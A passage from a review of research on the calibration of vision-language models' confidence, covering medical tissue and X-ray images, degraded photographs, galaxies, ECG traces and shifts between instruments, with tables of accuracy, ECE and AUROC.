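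The test partly measures a tendency to avoid choosing "none", which a model may have learned from exam questions where that option is rarely right. But the same tendency would cause errors in a laboratory, where a model might confidently label a stray pollen grain "not dividing" even when the prompt offers "none of these".

Fazla and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty on the questions it first answered correctly gave some indication of which answers would go wrong in the new versions. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter probability predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 when they added an option and 0.65 when they removed the right answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. Across all twelve models, the AUROC for the removed answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. So a model that chose "mild" with a low probability was more likely to pick a wrong diagnosis once "mild" was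 removed, perhaps because it had never clearly recognised the disease.

A user can't apply this result directly, because it covers only answers already known to be right, and the team considers the signal too weak to predict individual failures. It would often be simpler to run the first variant of the test by asking again with "none of the options" added. This takes one more request and shows whether the model keeps its answer.

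### A medical model that almost always writes 95

The two MedGemma models, which Google made by training its general Gemma 3 models on medical data, had the worst overall calibration in that study. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, November 2026) compared MedGemma-27B directly with Gemma-3-27B. Both models received the same prompt and 10,004 small images of colorectal tissue, followed by 7,180 from other patients. For each image, they had to choose one of nine tissue types, such as tumour, mucus or smooth muscle, and write a confidence from 0 to 100.

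| Measure | MedGemma-27B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first set | 40.6% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy, other patients | 35.2% | 30.9% |
| Different confidence values used, first set | 4 | 9 |
| ECE, held-out part of first set | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| AUROC, first set | 0.499 | 0.698 |
| AUROC, other patients | 0.528 | 0.709 |

MedGemma was more accurate, but it gave a confidence of 95 for 96% of the images, so its confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding an instruction to lower the confidence for ambiguous images lowered the average only from 95.18 to 95.11. Gemma 3 was just as overconfident, but its confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong.

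Platt scaling lowered MedGemma's ECE to 0.010, normally an excellent result. But its Brier score was 0.240, the same as if the model had given its average accuracy as its confidence for every image, so the rescaled confidence scores were still useless for finding mistakes.

Among the five tissue types MedGemma named most often, accuracy ranged from 23% for smooth muscle to 68%, while average confidence was between 95 and 97 for each type. Ranking the answers by MedGemma's past accuracy for the type named separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better than ranking them by confidence. A researcher with some labelled images can do the same by measuring the model's accuracy for each of the nine tissue types it can name.

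Agreement among answers to differently worded prompts also helped identify correct answers. The team asked about a sample of images using five prompts and weighted the results to represent the whole set. All five answers agreed for 11% of the images, and 78% of those answers were right. When no more than two answers agreed, the most common answer was right 18% of the time. Much of this signal came from one prompt with step-by-step rules, whose answers often differed from the other four when those were wrong.

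MedGemma's stated confidence was also more useful with that prompt, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65 on the two sets, but the model's accuracy was only 27%. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen their main prompt for its accuracy across tissue types in a pilot test, without looking at the confidence. A laboratory that picks a prompt this way could also end up with less useful confidence, so it needs to check the confidence with the exact prompt it will use.

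Medical training may not be what made the model's confidence less reliable, because both models ran on a university server that didn't reveal their exact versions, and they may have differed in other ways. The images also come from only 86 slides in the first set and 25 in the second, which makes the results less certain than thousands of images would suggest. But the images were readable, since a small conventional classifier trained on this task reached 91% accuracy on the second set.

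### Some matching models are underconfident

Overconfidence is common in models that write their answers, but models that match images to labels can err in either direction. Such a model computes a similarity sₖ between the image and a short description of each class, such as "An H&E image of tumour" (H&E is the standard tissue stain), and converts the similarities to probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(τ · sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sⱼ)

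The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it depends strongly on the scale factor τ. With similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, the top class gets a probability of 95% if τ is 100 and 43% if τ is 10. The chosen label is the same in both cases.

In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (September 2025), Basu, Shamshad and colleagues tested PLIP and QuiltNet, two pathology models that match images with text, on three collections of tissue images to get a baseline for their own training method.

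| Tissue collection | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather (colorectal) | PLIP | 57.8% | 74% | 0.163 |
| Kather (colorectal) | QuiltNet | 60.4% | 58% | 0.042 |
| PanNuke | PLIP | 56.4% | 76% | 0.193 |
| PanNuke | QuiltNet | 55.6% | 79% | 0.239 |
| DigestPath | PLIP | 80.5% | 74% | 0.061 |
| DigestPath | QuiltNet | 53.4% | 73% | 0.199 |

QuiltNet was underconfident on the Kather images by only about two points, and PLIP was underconfident on DigestPath. PLIP's average confidence was nearly the same on all three collections, while its accuracy ranged from 56% to 81%. It was underconfident on DigestPath because its accuracy was higher there without a matching rise in confidence. Lowering PLIP's confidence to suit PanNuke would therefore make it more underconfident on DigestPath.

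Underconfidence was clearest on chest X-rays. MedCLIP, a matching model, was right 79% of the time on one collection with an average confidence of 50%, and 48% of the time on another with an average confidence of 34%. These averages are close to what an even split would give, 50% for two classes and 33% for three, which suggests that the model's scale factor was too small for its probabilities to be informative.

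Basu and colleagues don't report how well these confidences separate right answers from wrong ones in that comparison. Sinhal and colleagues report this for colorectal tissue, where PLIP had an AUROC of 0.59 on both of their sets and QuiltNet had 0.67 and 0.68. Wording also mattered here, since PLIP's 0.59 came from averaging four descriptions of each class and a single description gave 0.71 on the first set.

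### Very little evidence from research microscopes

Tissue slides are microscope images, but they come from clinical practice, with standard stains and familiar categories. A biologist may have fluorescence images of a labelled protein, electron micrographs of an organelle, or images of spores from a plant disease. There is very little evidence for such images. Fazla and colleagues' study has 210 microscopy questions, compared with 1,470 from the other seven imaging types, and doesn't break down results by kind of microscope. With so few questions, an AUROC for one model has a standard error of about 0.04, so even a moderate difference between two measures could be due to chance.

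Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger collection, PlantMicro, in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding*. It has 9,718 questions about 5,410 light, fluorescence and electron microscope images of plants and their diseases. Its metrics cover accuracy, counting errors and the position of objects, but not confidence. One of the paper's tables uses the word "calibration" to mean putting a worked example in the prompt.

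Its accuracy results show why a confidence score would be useful. GPT-5 identified the type of microscope 98% of the time, but the host plant only 35% and the pathogen 43%, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time. When it counted objects such as spores, it was off by about two on average, in images that averaged eight objects. Wei and colleagues examined a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and attributed most of them to missing biological knowledge. For example, the model correctly described oval spores but then called them nematode eggs.

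GPT-5 is more than 60 points less accurate at naming the plant than at naming the microscope, so its confidence should fall by the same amount if it is well calibrated. PlantMicro already has the questions and answers needed to test this, and a researcher would only have to ask each model how confident it is in each answer.

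## What happens to confidence as image quality falls?

Most of the tests so far used good-quality images. Wei and colleagues, for example, built PlantMicro from curated and standardised micrographs. In a working laboratory, the focus drifts, the lamp dims and software compresses the files.

Researchers test whether confidence falls along with accuracy by taking clean images with known answers and digitally degrading them in steps, while keeping the questions the same. They then plot accuracy and mean confidence against the severity of the degradation. If accuracy drops further below confidence as severity increases, the model is becoming more overconfident. Many studies use the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers.

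### An early result from closed models

*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 photographs with easy questions and 29 with deliberately tricky ones. The researchers applied noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities and marked the answers by hand. As image quality fell, accuracy dropped but stated confidence stayed high, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rose. For example, GPT-4V reported the tag on a sheep's ear in a clean photograph, but answered that nothing was unusual after some noise was added. It stated 95% confidence both times.

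The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged images, and the team left these refusals out of the scores. The calibration errors therefore cover only the images that a model answered questions about. GPT-4V had the lowest errors, probably partly because it refused far more of the blurred images than the other two models did. The models also mistook a few noisy photographs for pointillist paintings.

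### Two small models in the dark

These closed models didn't provide token probabilities, so the team couldn't check whether the probabilities followed the damage any better. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) makes that comparison for Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open models with about 2 billion parameters. The models had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs from four options. They saw each photograph clean and with six kinds of damage, each at three severities, and they gave 3,800 answers in total.

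The table gives some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B. "Resampling" means shrinking an image and enlarging it again.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe JPEG compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe resampling | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
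| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Token probability had an AUROC of at least 0.92 wherever the model made mistakes, except under glare (0.82 to 0.91) and in severe darkness.

Some of these figures are based on very few mistakes. The paper calls the advantage of token probability statistically robust in four conditions, but Qwen2-VL made only one mistake in each. The evidence is better for moderate darkness, severe motion blur and severe resampling, because the model made seven or eight mistakes in each and the confidence intervals for the two signals still don't overlap.

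Severe darkness cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would achieve, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its average token probability went from 0.94 to 0.84. (SmolVLM almost never stated a confidence when asked.)

The AUROC of token probability also fell close to chance in severe darkness, but an ideal model's would too, since nothing separates lucky guesses from unlucky ones. An ideal model would, however, have lowered its confidence to about 25%. The ECE clearly showed the failure to do this, at 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability, so the ECE was more informative on these images than the AUROC, the paper's preferred metric.

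The size of the collapse is uncertain. In a follow-up dated one day later, Ferdous ran the same model on the same photographs with the same kinds of damage, and it scored 60% in severe darkness. The follow-up gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, which may explain part of the difference. The first study also used only 100 photographs per condition, all of food, and one prompt for each model.

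### A correction that made things worse

The first study also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with temperature scaling, which fits a single number, T, on clean images. The usual form for a single confidence c is

c′ = σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T)

with σ as in Platt scaling. On the clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 90%, so it was underconfident. The fitted T was 0.50, which turns 0.90 into 0.988, and the ECE on clean images fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

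The same correction also raised the model's confidence on dark images, where it was already far too high. The ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness, and it also rose in moderate darkness and under severe glare, motion blur and resampling.

The paper correctly explains that rescaling a nearly constant signal can't add information to it, but the correction also went in the wrong direction. Confidence needed to rise on the clean images and fall on the dark ones. A single function of the stated confidence can't do both if the model outputs 0.90 for almost every image.

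### How much damage is enough?

A severity of 3 in one study may be much milder than a 3 in another, and neither corresponds to anything a user can measure. Fauzan and Surya avoided this problem by simulating fog with visibility specified in metres. The table shows how well Qwen3-VL-2B identified an object from four options.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Mean option probability | Mean stated confidence |
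|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| Blank grey image | 26% | 82% | 90% |

The model's confidence fell only to the level it gives for a blank picture, so an average confidence of 80% to 90% does not show that this model can see anything in the image. At visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in a similar underwater simulation, answers with an option probability of at least 90% were right only 45% of the time.

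Option probability still ranked the answers well in moderate fog. Its AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, but fell to 0.53 at 1.95 metres. SmolVLM2 was the only one of the five models in the study whose option probability fell along with its accuracy, and it was underconfident even on clear images.

Fauzan and Surya also converted the five standard ImageNet-C fog levels to visibilities of about 55 to 110 metres. These distances are approximate because they depend on an estimate of depth in each photograph. At those levels, all five models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clean images, so anyone testing only the standard levels would have concluded that fog hardly matters. A laboratory that runs its own test should therefore keep degrading the images until accuracy falls to chance.

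Accuracy can also hide the effects of mild image damage. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of damage in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy even as the probabilities behind the answers became less reliable. For example, models gave less probability to some right answers and more to some wrong ones. The team chose the 849 test questions because their answers tended to change when the image was damaged, so the results don't show how common this is.

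### Making only the image or only the question unclear

Wang and colleagues used VLM-UQBench to test whether a model's uncertainty rises when only one part of the input gets worse. They first posted the benchmark in February 2026 and later added newer models. For each clean image and question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much these disagreed. They then damaged the image or the question and repeated the measurement. The uncertainty reflection rate is the share of cases in which uncertainty rose:

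URR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Uᵢ(damaged) > Uᵢ(clean)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Random variation alone produces a rise in a little under half of cases, so the team looked for rates clearly above that level.

Across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, damaging the image produced such a rate in 117 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and type of damage. Changing the question did so in 61 of 120 combinations. Making the question fit the image badly, for example by hiding the object the question was about, did so in only 16 of 40.

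The type of damage also mattered. Noise in the image raised uncertainty in 61% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, but changes in brightness raised it in only 53% to 61%. Rewriting a question to ask for an opinion raised uncertainty in 72% to 80% of cases, and adding typing errors raised it in 48% to 61%. A low rate is not always a failure, because a question with a few typing errors is often still clear.

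A rise in uncertainty was also a weak sign of a new mistake. In tests with computer-drawn scenes, it had a median AUROC of only 0.60 for identifying which correct answers became wrong. Uncertainty on the damaged input alone did somewhat better, at 0.69.

The benchmark also includes real photographs taken by blind users. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the questions about photographs that at least four of five annotators had marked as low quality, compared with 3% for clean photographs. The rates were 51% and 1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 46% and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiple-choice tests without a "cannot tell" option can't measure these refusals, so they may make models look worse than they are in open use. Still, the two Gemini models answered about half of the questions about low-quality photographs.

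### From photographs to instruments

Most of the simulated damage resembles something that goes wrong with scientific images.

| Simulated damage | Microscope | Telescope | Scanned figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | Specimen out of focus | Poor focus or turbulent air | Page not flat on the glass |
| Motion blur | Vibrating or drifting stage | Tracking error | Page moved during the scan |
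| Noise | Weak fluorescence | Faint source or short exposure | Grainy photocopy |
| Darkness | Dim lamp or faded dye | Short exposure | Underexposed photograph of a page |
| Glare | Overexposure | Bright star or moonlight | Reflection from glossy paper |
| JPEG compression | Compressed slide scan | Compressed preview | Compressed PDF |
| Resampling | Slide shrunk to fit a size limit | Cut-out enlarged from a few pixels | Low-resolution scan |

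These simulations only roughly match the flaws in real scientific images. Shrinking the food photographs to 30% of their width and enlarging them again lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by just four points, probably because the dish fills most of the frame. A dividing cell fills a tiny part of a pathologist's counting area, so a similar reduction could erase the detail that identifies it. A good telescope cut-out may be mostly black sky, so darkness there doesn't necessarily indicate poor quality. The simulations also leave out tissue folds, air bubbles, satellite trails and print that shows through thin paper.

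None of these studies degraded micrographs, medical scans, telescope images or scanned pages step by step. Sui and colleagues came closest, since their questions include charts and maps. Oamen and colleagues blurred individual chart labels but didn't record confidence. A researcher could start by blurring PlantMicro's micrographs in steps. The existing results also don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

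### Checking the image before asking the model

Suppose a model with the accuracy Qwen2-VL had in the first study interprets 900 clean images and 100 severely dark ones. It would make about 9 mistakes on the clean images and 78 on the dark ones. If its stated confidence is 90% for nearly all 1,000 images, no confidence threshold will remove the dark ones without also removing most of the clean ones.

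A program that measures average brightness can separate the darkened images from the clean ones. If a typical clean image has an average pixel value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, cutting the brightness to 15% lowers this to 18. Rejecting every image with an average below 40 would remove the dark ones and leave about 9 mistakes in 900 answers. The check works because it measures the image directly and doesn't rely on the model to detect a problem.

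Similar programs can measure sharpness or count overexposed pixels, but each has weaknesses. A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Noise also produces abrupt changes, so a blurred but noisy image can pass as sharp. A laboratory therefore needs to set limits for each instrument by degrading its own labelled images in steps and finding where the model's accuracy starts to fall.

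A confidence threshold is still useful for images that pass the check. In the follow-up study, Ferdous set a threshold on token probability that accepted 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the damaged ones. In severe darkness, it accepted only 39% of the answers from Qwen2-VL-7B, stored at reduced precision to save memory, and all of those were right. With so few accepted answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The 2B model at the same precision did worse. Under severe glare, 65% of its answers passed the threshold, and 18% of those were wrong.

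Ferdous recommends an image-quality check even for the larger model, because its accuracy fell to 80% and its confidence became less informative in severe darkness. Fauzan and Surya similarly suggest estimating visibility before querying the model. Neither tested such a check, so it is still unknown how many mistakes it would prevent on real instruments. It would miss a single smeared label in an otherwise clear figure, and it would accept a sharp, well-lit image of something the model has never seen.

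## What happens when the subject or the instrument is unfamiliar?

When a sharp image shows an unfamiliar subject or comes from an unfamiliar instrument, the model itself has to give the warning, by lowering its confidence or answering "unknown".

### Photographs and galaxies

Wang and Nalisnick looked for both kinds of warning in six models dating from July 2024 to February 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 11B, and four Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and the journal version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), has the same main conclusions.

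On everyday photographs, the models became much more reliable when a sentence added to the prompt allowed them to answer "unknown" for ambiguous images. The team damaged 1,000 photographs with noise, blur and other effects and asked the models to sort them into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. With the added sentence, the models rejected more of the badly damaged images, and their accuracy on the rest stayed far higher, in some cases close to perfect. They also did well at rejecting clean photographs of things outside the ten categories. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of these and only about 2% of the photographs that belonged.

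Letting the models reject images improved their accuracy only marginally on galaxies. The team took 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2 and asked the models to choose between a smooth round galaxy, a smooth cigar-shaped one, a disc seen edge-on, and a spiral without a central bar. They divided the images into three groups by how many volunteers agreed on the most popular label: more than 75%, 50% to 75%, or less than 50%. The models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement grew, but their confidence, which the team measured by sampling several answers, stayed flat.

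Some of the volunteers' disagreement may have been over distinctions the models did not have to make. Volunteers could choose from more categories, so a galaxy that split them between "barred spiral" and "unbarred spiral" counted as ambiguous, although the models could choose only one of those labels. The labels in the third group are also less certain, which lowers the accuracy any model could reach. But a well-calibrated model's confidence falls whenever its accuracy does, whatever the reason, and these models' confidence did not fall.

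### Twenty captions of one galaxy

To see whether the models registered the ambiguity at all, Wang and Nalisnick had them describe each image 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second program converted each caption into a vector, eᵢ, such that captions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The caption-diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of captions:

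D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

With n = 20 captions, there are 190 pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.95, D is 0.05. If ten captions describe a smooth galaxy and ten describe a spiral, with a similarity of 0.95 within each set and 0.5 between them, D rises to 0.29.

On the photographs, the score rose with the amount of damage, and captions were more diverse for images that a model rejected than for those it classified. On the galaxies, the score stayed flat, as did the confidence. Wang and Nalisnick suggest using the score to predict whether an "unknown" option will work for a given kind of image. This can be done without correct answers, but it requires some way to tell which images are ambiguous, such as the volunteers' votes.

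The flat score could partly reflect how it was measured. For galaxies, the model was prompted to write as an expert astronomer, which probably made all the captions sound alike. A general-purpose program may also give nearly the same vector to "a smooth disc with no arms" and "a smooth disc with faint arms", although the difference determines the class. This can't explain why the sampled answers were equally steady, since they were measured without caption vectors.

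In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both results. They find that a model's internal representation of an image can be overconfident before the model generates any text, so resampling produces the same answer even when the image is ambiguous. They address this by making small changes to the image while keeping the question fixed, then measuring how much the answers vary. Applying this method to the Galaxy Zoo images would show whether the models' answers remain steady when the images change slightly.

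### Heart traces and scribbles

The third test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which plot the heart's electrical activity. The models received 1,000 real traces, half normal and half abnormal, and 500 fakes made of random lines. They had to answer "normal" or "abnormal", or "unknown" if the image didn't look like an ECG or they couldn't classify it. GPT-4o-mini rejected every fake, but only 36% of the images it rejected were fakes (a precision of 0.36). The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

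| Model | Fakes rejected, of 500 | Real traces rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 154 | about 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 497 | about 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 500 | about 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 486 | about 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 500 | about 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | about 889 |

GPT-4o-mini's precision in rejecting fake heart traces was hardly better than the 0.33 it would have scored by rejecting every image. The fakes were tangled scribbles that can be told from real traces without any knowledge of cardiology, yet Wang and Nalisnick attribute the failure to too little expertise. Qwen 2 7B told the two apart almost perfectly, while a newer model ten times its size rejected three-quarters of the real traces.

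The prompt may explain the odd ranking, because it gave two reasons for answering "unknown". A model that recognises a real ECG but can't tell whether it is normal should answer "unknown", which is a sign of good self-knowledge. Accepting nearly all the real traces, as Qwen 2 7B did, is good performance only if the model then classified them correctly. The paper scores only the rejections, so GPT-4o-mini may have been either overcautious or right about its own limits.

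Tests on newer models leave open whether they know when they can't read an image. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026) gave 1,488 traces to GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but asked only for "Normal" or "Abnormal". In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) tested whether models would reject 250 questions that didn't fit the type of image shown, including 56 in the ECG category. GPT-4o handled 99.2% of the 250 correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B 98.8%. Spotting an obviously wrong type of image therefore seems to be solved for good general models, at least in a test with set answer choices, but this shows little about whether they know when they can't read an image of the right type.

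### Is missing knowledge the cause?

Wang and Nalisnick's explanation, that the models lack the knowledge to recognise an ambiguous galaxy, is plausible, but their comparison changes both the subject of the images and the source of the ambiguity. The team made the photographs ambiguous by damaging them, whereas the galaxies were ambiguous by nature. This matters because a viewer can see noise without knowing what the picture shows, while an image of an ambiguous galaxy can look clean. A researcher would need to test the models on damaged galaxy images, or on undamaged photographs of familiar things that people disagree about, to separate the two explanations.

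*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) comes close to the second test, but it uses eight conventional image classifiers instead of vision-language models. One of its two collections has 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. On half of the photographs, all eight classifiers agreed while the people did not. This figure exaggerates the mismatch because it counts occasional mistakes as disagreement. If 51 people each mislabelled 2% of the photographs at random, 64% of the photographs would have at least one wrong label. A more informative measure is the correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and human disagreement, which was only 0.24 to 0.55 across this collection and one of facial expressions. Even one of the smallest classifiers labelled 93% of the animals and vehicles correctly, so familiarity with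 a subject isn't enough to make uncertainty follow ambiguity closely.

Medical models offer a second check because they have extra training in the subject. In Cao and Peng's test, MedGemma-4B, MedGemma-27B and the general model Qwen2-VL-2B each answered 51.2% of the ordinary medical questions correctly, but they detected 52%, 86% and 24%, respectively, of the questions that didn't fit their image. An older medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, detected only 4.4% of these mismatches, but it was also the worst at the ordinary questions, so its result is weak evidence either way. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a pilot study of six models on brain MRI scans, found that the medically trained models were better at finding tumours, but their stated confidence was no more reliable. The most accurate of the six was also the most overconfident when it was wrong.

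Knowledge may therefore be necessary for recognising ambiguity, but it doesn't appear to be sufficient.

### Newer models on galaxies

The best evidence on whether the galaxy result still holds comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues' *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026). That August, they tested Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Llama 3.2 11B, the last of which was also in the original study, on about 2,200 galaxies from two recent surveys. Each model worked through Galaxy Zoo's decision tree, which asks first about overall shape and then about details such as the number of spiral arms. They used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

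Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate model, scoring 52% on ground-based images and 57% on images from the Euclid space telescope. The human benchmark was 73% and 69% respectively, and random guessing would have scored about 34%. Llama 3.2 did no better than guessing on the ground-based images. For most of the models, however, answers with higher confidence were more often right and agreed better with the volunteers' votes.

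This result seems to contradict the earlier one, but the two studies grouped their answers differently. Wang and Nalisnick asked one question about every galaxy and compared clear galaxies with ambiguous ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues pooled 13 questions with different numbers of options. A model could have high confidence on the easy questions and low confidence on the hard ones without distinguishing a clear galaxy from an ambiguous one. Plotting confidence against accuracy separately for each question would show whether this explains the different results.

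A third result, from GPT-5-mini, falls in between. When Tanoglidis and colleagues asked it repeatedly about possible dwarf galaxies, its answers followed the volunteers' votes on average but not reliably for individual candidates.

Wang and Nalisnick had suggested using expert knowledge to guide models through the decision tree, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tried something close to this. Adding astronomers' descriptions of what to look for slightly lowered overall accuracy, though it raised accuracy on the four hardest questions by up to 3 points. Larger Qwen3.5 models, with up to 122 billion parameters, scored within about 1.3 points of the 9B model. Other galaxy tasks may be easier. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (2026) reports that a group of small models matched trained experts at spotting mergers in simulated images.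 The test used only 41 galaxies, so the 95% interval for the models' accuracy is wide, from 69% to 96%.

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. To repeat the work on these models, researchers would need only the public Galaxy Zoo images and votes, and a prompt for the model's confidence.

### From one hospital's images to another's

An instrument can be unfamiliar even when the subject is not. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration changes when a medical model moves between image collections. They ran more than 1,600 experiments, testing eight models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. These models match images to labels instead of writing answers, so the numbers don't apply directly to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

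The team tuned each model's class descriptions on 16 labelled images per class, then tested the model on images from the same source and on other collections of the same type. The table shows results for six of the 12 settings, with no correction for calibration.

| Images | Model | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, other collections | ECE, same source | ECE, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
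| Retina | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.2% | 32.9% | 0.044 | 0.337 |
| Retina | BioMedCLIP | 67.5% | 59.5% | 0.039 | 0.151 |
| Tissue | PLIP | 85.4% | 52.8% | 0.070 | 0.186 |
| Tissue | QuiltNet | 86.7% | 46.5% | 0.062 | 0.282 |
| Chest X-ray | BioMedCLIP | 73.6% | 74.6% | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| Chest X-ray | MedCLIP | 65.8% | 79.2% | 0.240 | 0.290 |

Calibration error rose in all 12 settings, including the two chest X-ray settings, where accuracy also rose. MedCLIP is probably underconfident on the X-rays, as it was in Basu and colleagues' X-ray tests. Moving to new images can therefore make a model underconfident as well as overconfident. The collections also differ in their labels and in how common each label is, so a new scanner or hospital accounts for only part of these changes.

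Models with medical pretraining were generally better calibrated than general-purpose ones, but MedCLIP's calibration on X-rays was among the worst. Sharifdeen and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the training data matters as well as its subject, because BioMedCLIP learned from a much larger biomedical collection than MedCLIP did.

A laboratory can't avoid the problem by choosing whichever calibration method works best on its own images. The team ranked seven methods by their calibration error on the original source and again on each new collection. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, so a method's rank on the original source was almost no help in predicting its rank on a new collection.

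### Satellite images under cloud

In August 2026, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues ran a similar test on satellite and aerial images, reported in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders. None of these systems generates text. Eight encoders had learned from images of the Earth and seven from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline.

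On clear images, the encoders trained on photographs and those trained on Earth images had nearly the same accuracy (about 84%) and calibration error (0.034 in one group and 0.038 in the other). When artificial clouds were added at the middle of five severity levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and calibration error rose to 0.241 for the encoders trained on photographs and 0.400 for those trained on Earth images. The encoders trained on Earth images were also more overconfident at every severity of sensor noise and motion blur. Lehmann and colleagues warn that the groups differ in design and size as well as in training images. Training on photographs also often includes artificial blur and colour changes, which may have prepared those encoders for damaged images.

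Measurements inside the encoders suggest how this happens. When the images were damaged, the Earth-trained encoders' representations kept more of their original arrangement than the others' did, although accuracy fell by about as much. If the numbers that reach the classifier hardly change, its confidence is unlikely to fall much. Stability can't be the whole cause, however, because one Earth-trained encoder, Panopticon, had a stable representation and was still the least overconfident encoder.

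Abstaining on the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on the rest when images were clear, but this gain shrank to zero as the clouds thickened. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, didn't reduce the Earth-trained encoders' calibration error under cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

### Why a correction fails to transfer

The last result follows from what a calibration map is. Let a_old(c) be the share of answers with confidence c that are right on the old images. The best possible map replaces each confidence with that share:

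g(c) = a_old(c)

On the new images, the share that is right is a_new(c). As long as the map gives different confidences different values, the error after correction is

ECE_new = Σ w(c) · |a_new(c) − a_old(c)|

where the sum runs over the confidence levels and w(c) is the share of new answers at each. The map was perfect on the old images, so all of this error comes from the change in accuracy. More labelled examples from the old instrument would not reduce it.

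Suppose a model reads cells in images from an old scanner and is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence. A calibration map fitted to that scanner leaves 0.9 unchanged. On a new scanner, the model is right on only 55% of its answers at 0.9. A researcher who accepts 1,000 of them expects 100 mistakes and gets 450. Refitting the map on equal numbers of answers from both scanners turns 0.9 into 0.725, which is 17.5 points too low for the old scanner and 17.5 points too high for the new one. To be accurate for both, the map would also need the scanner as an input.

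It may seem that covariate shift should be harmless here, since the correct label for any given image stays the same. But many different images share a confidence of 0.9, and the mix can change:

a(c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · a(k, c)

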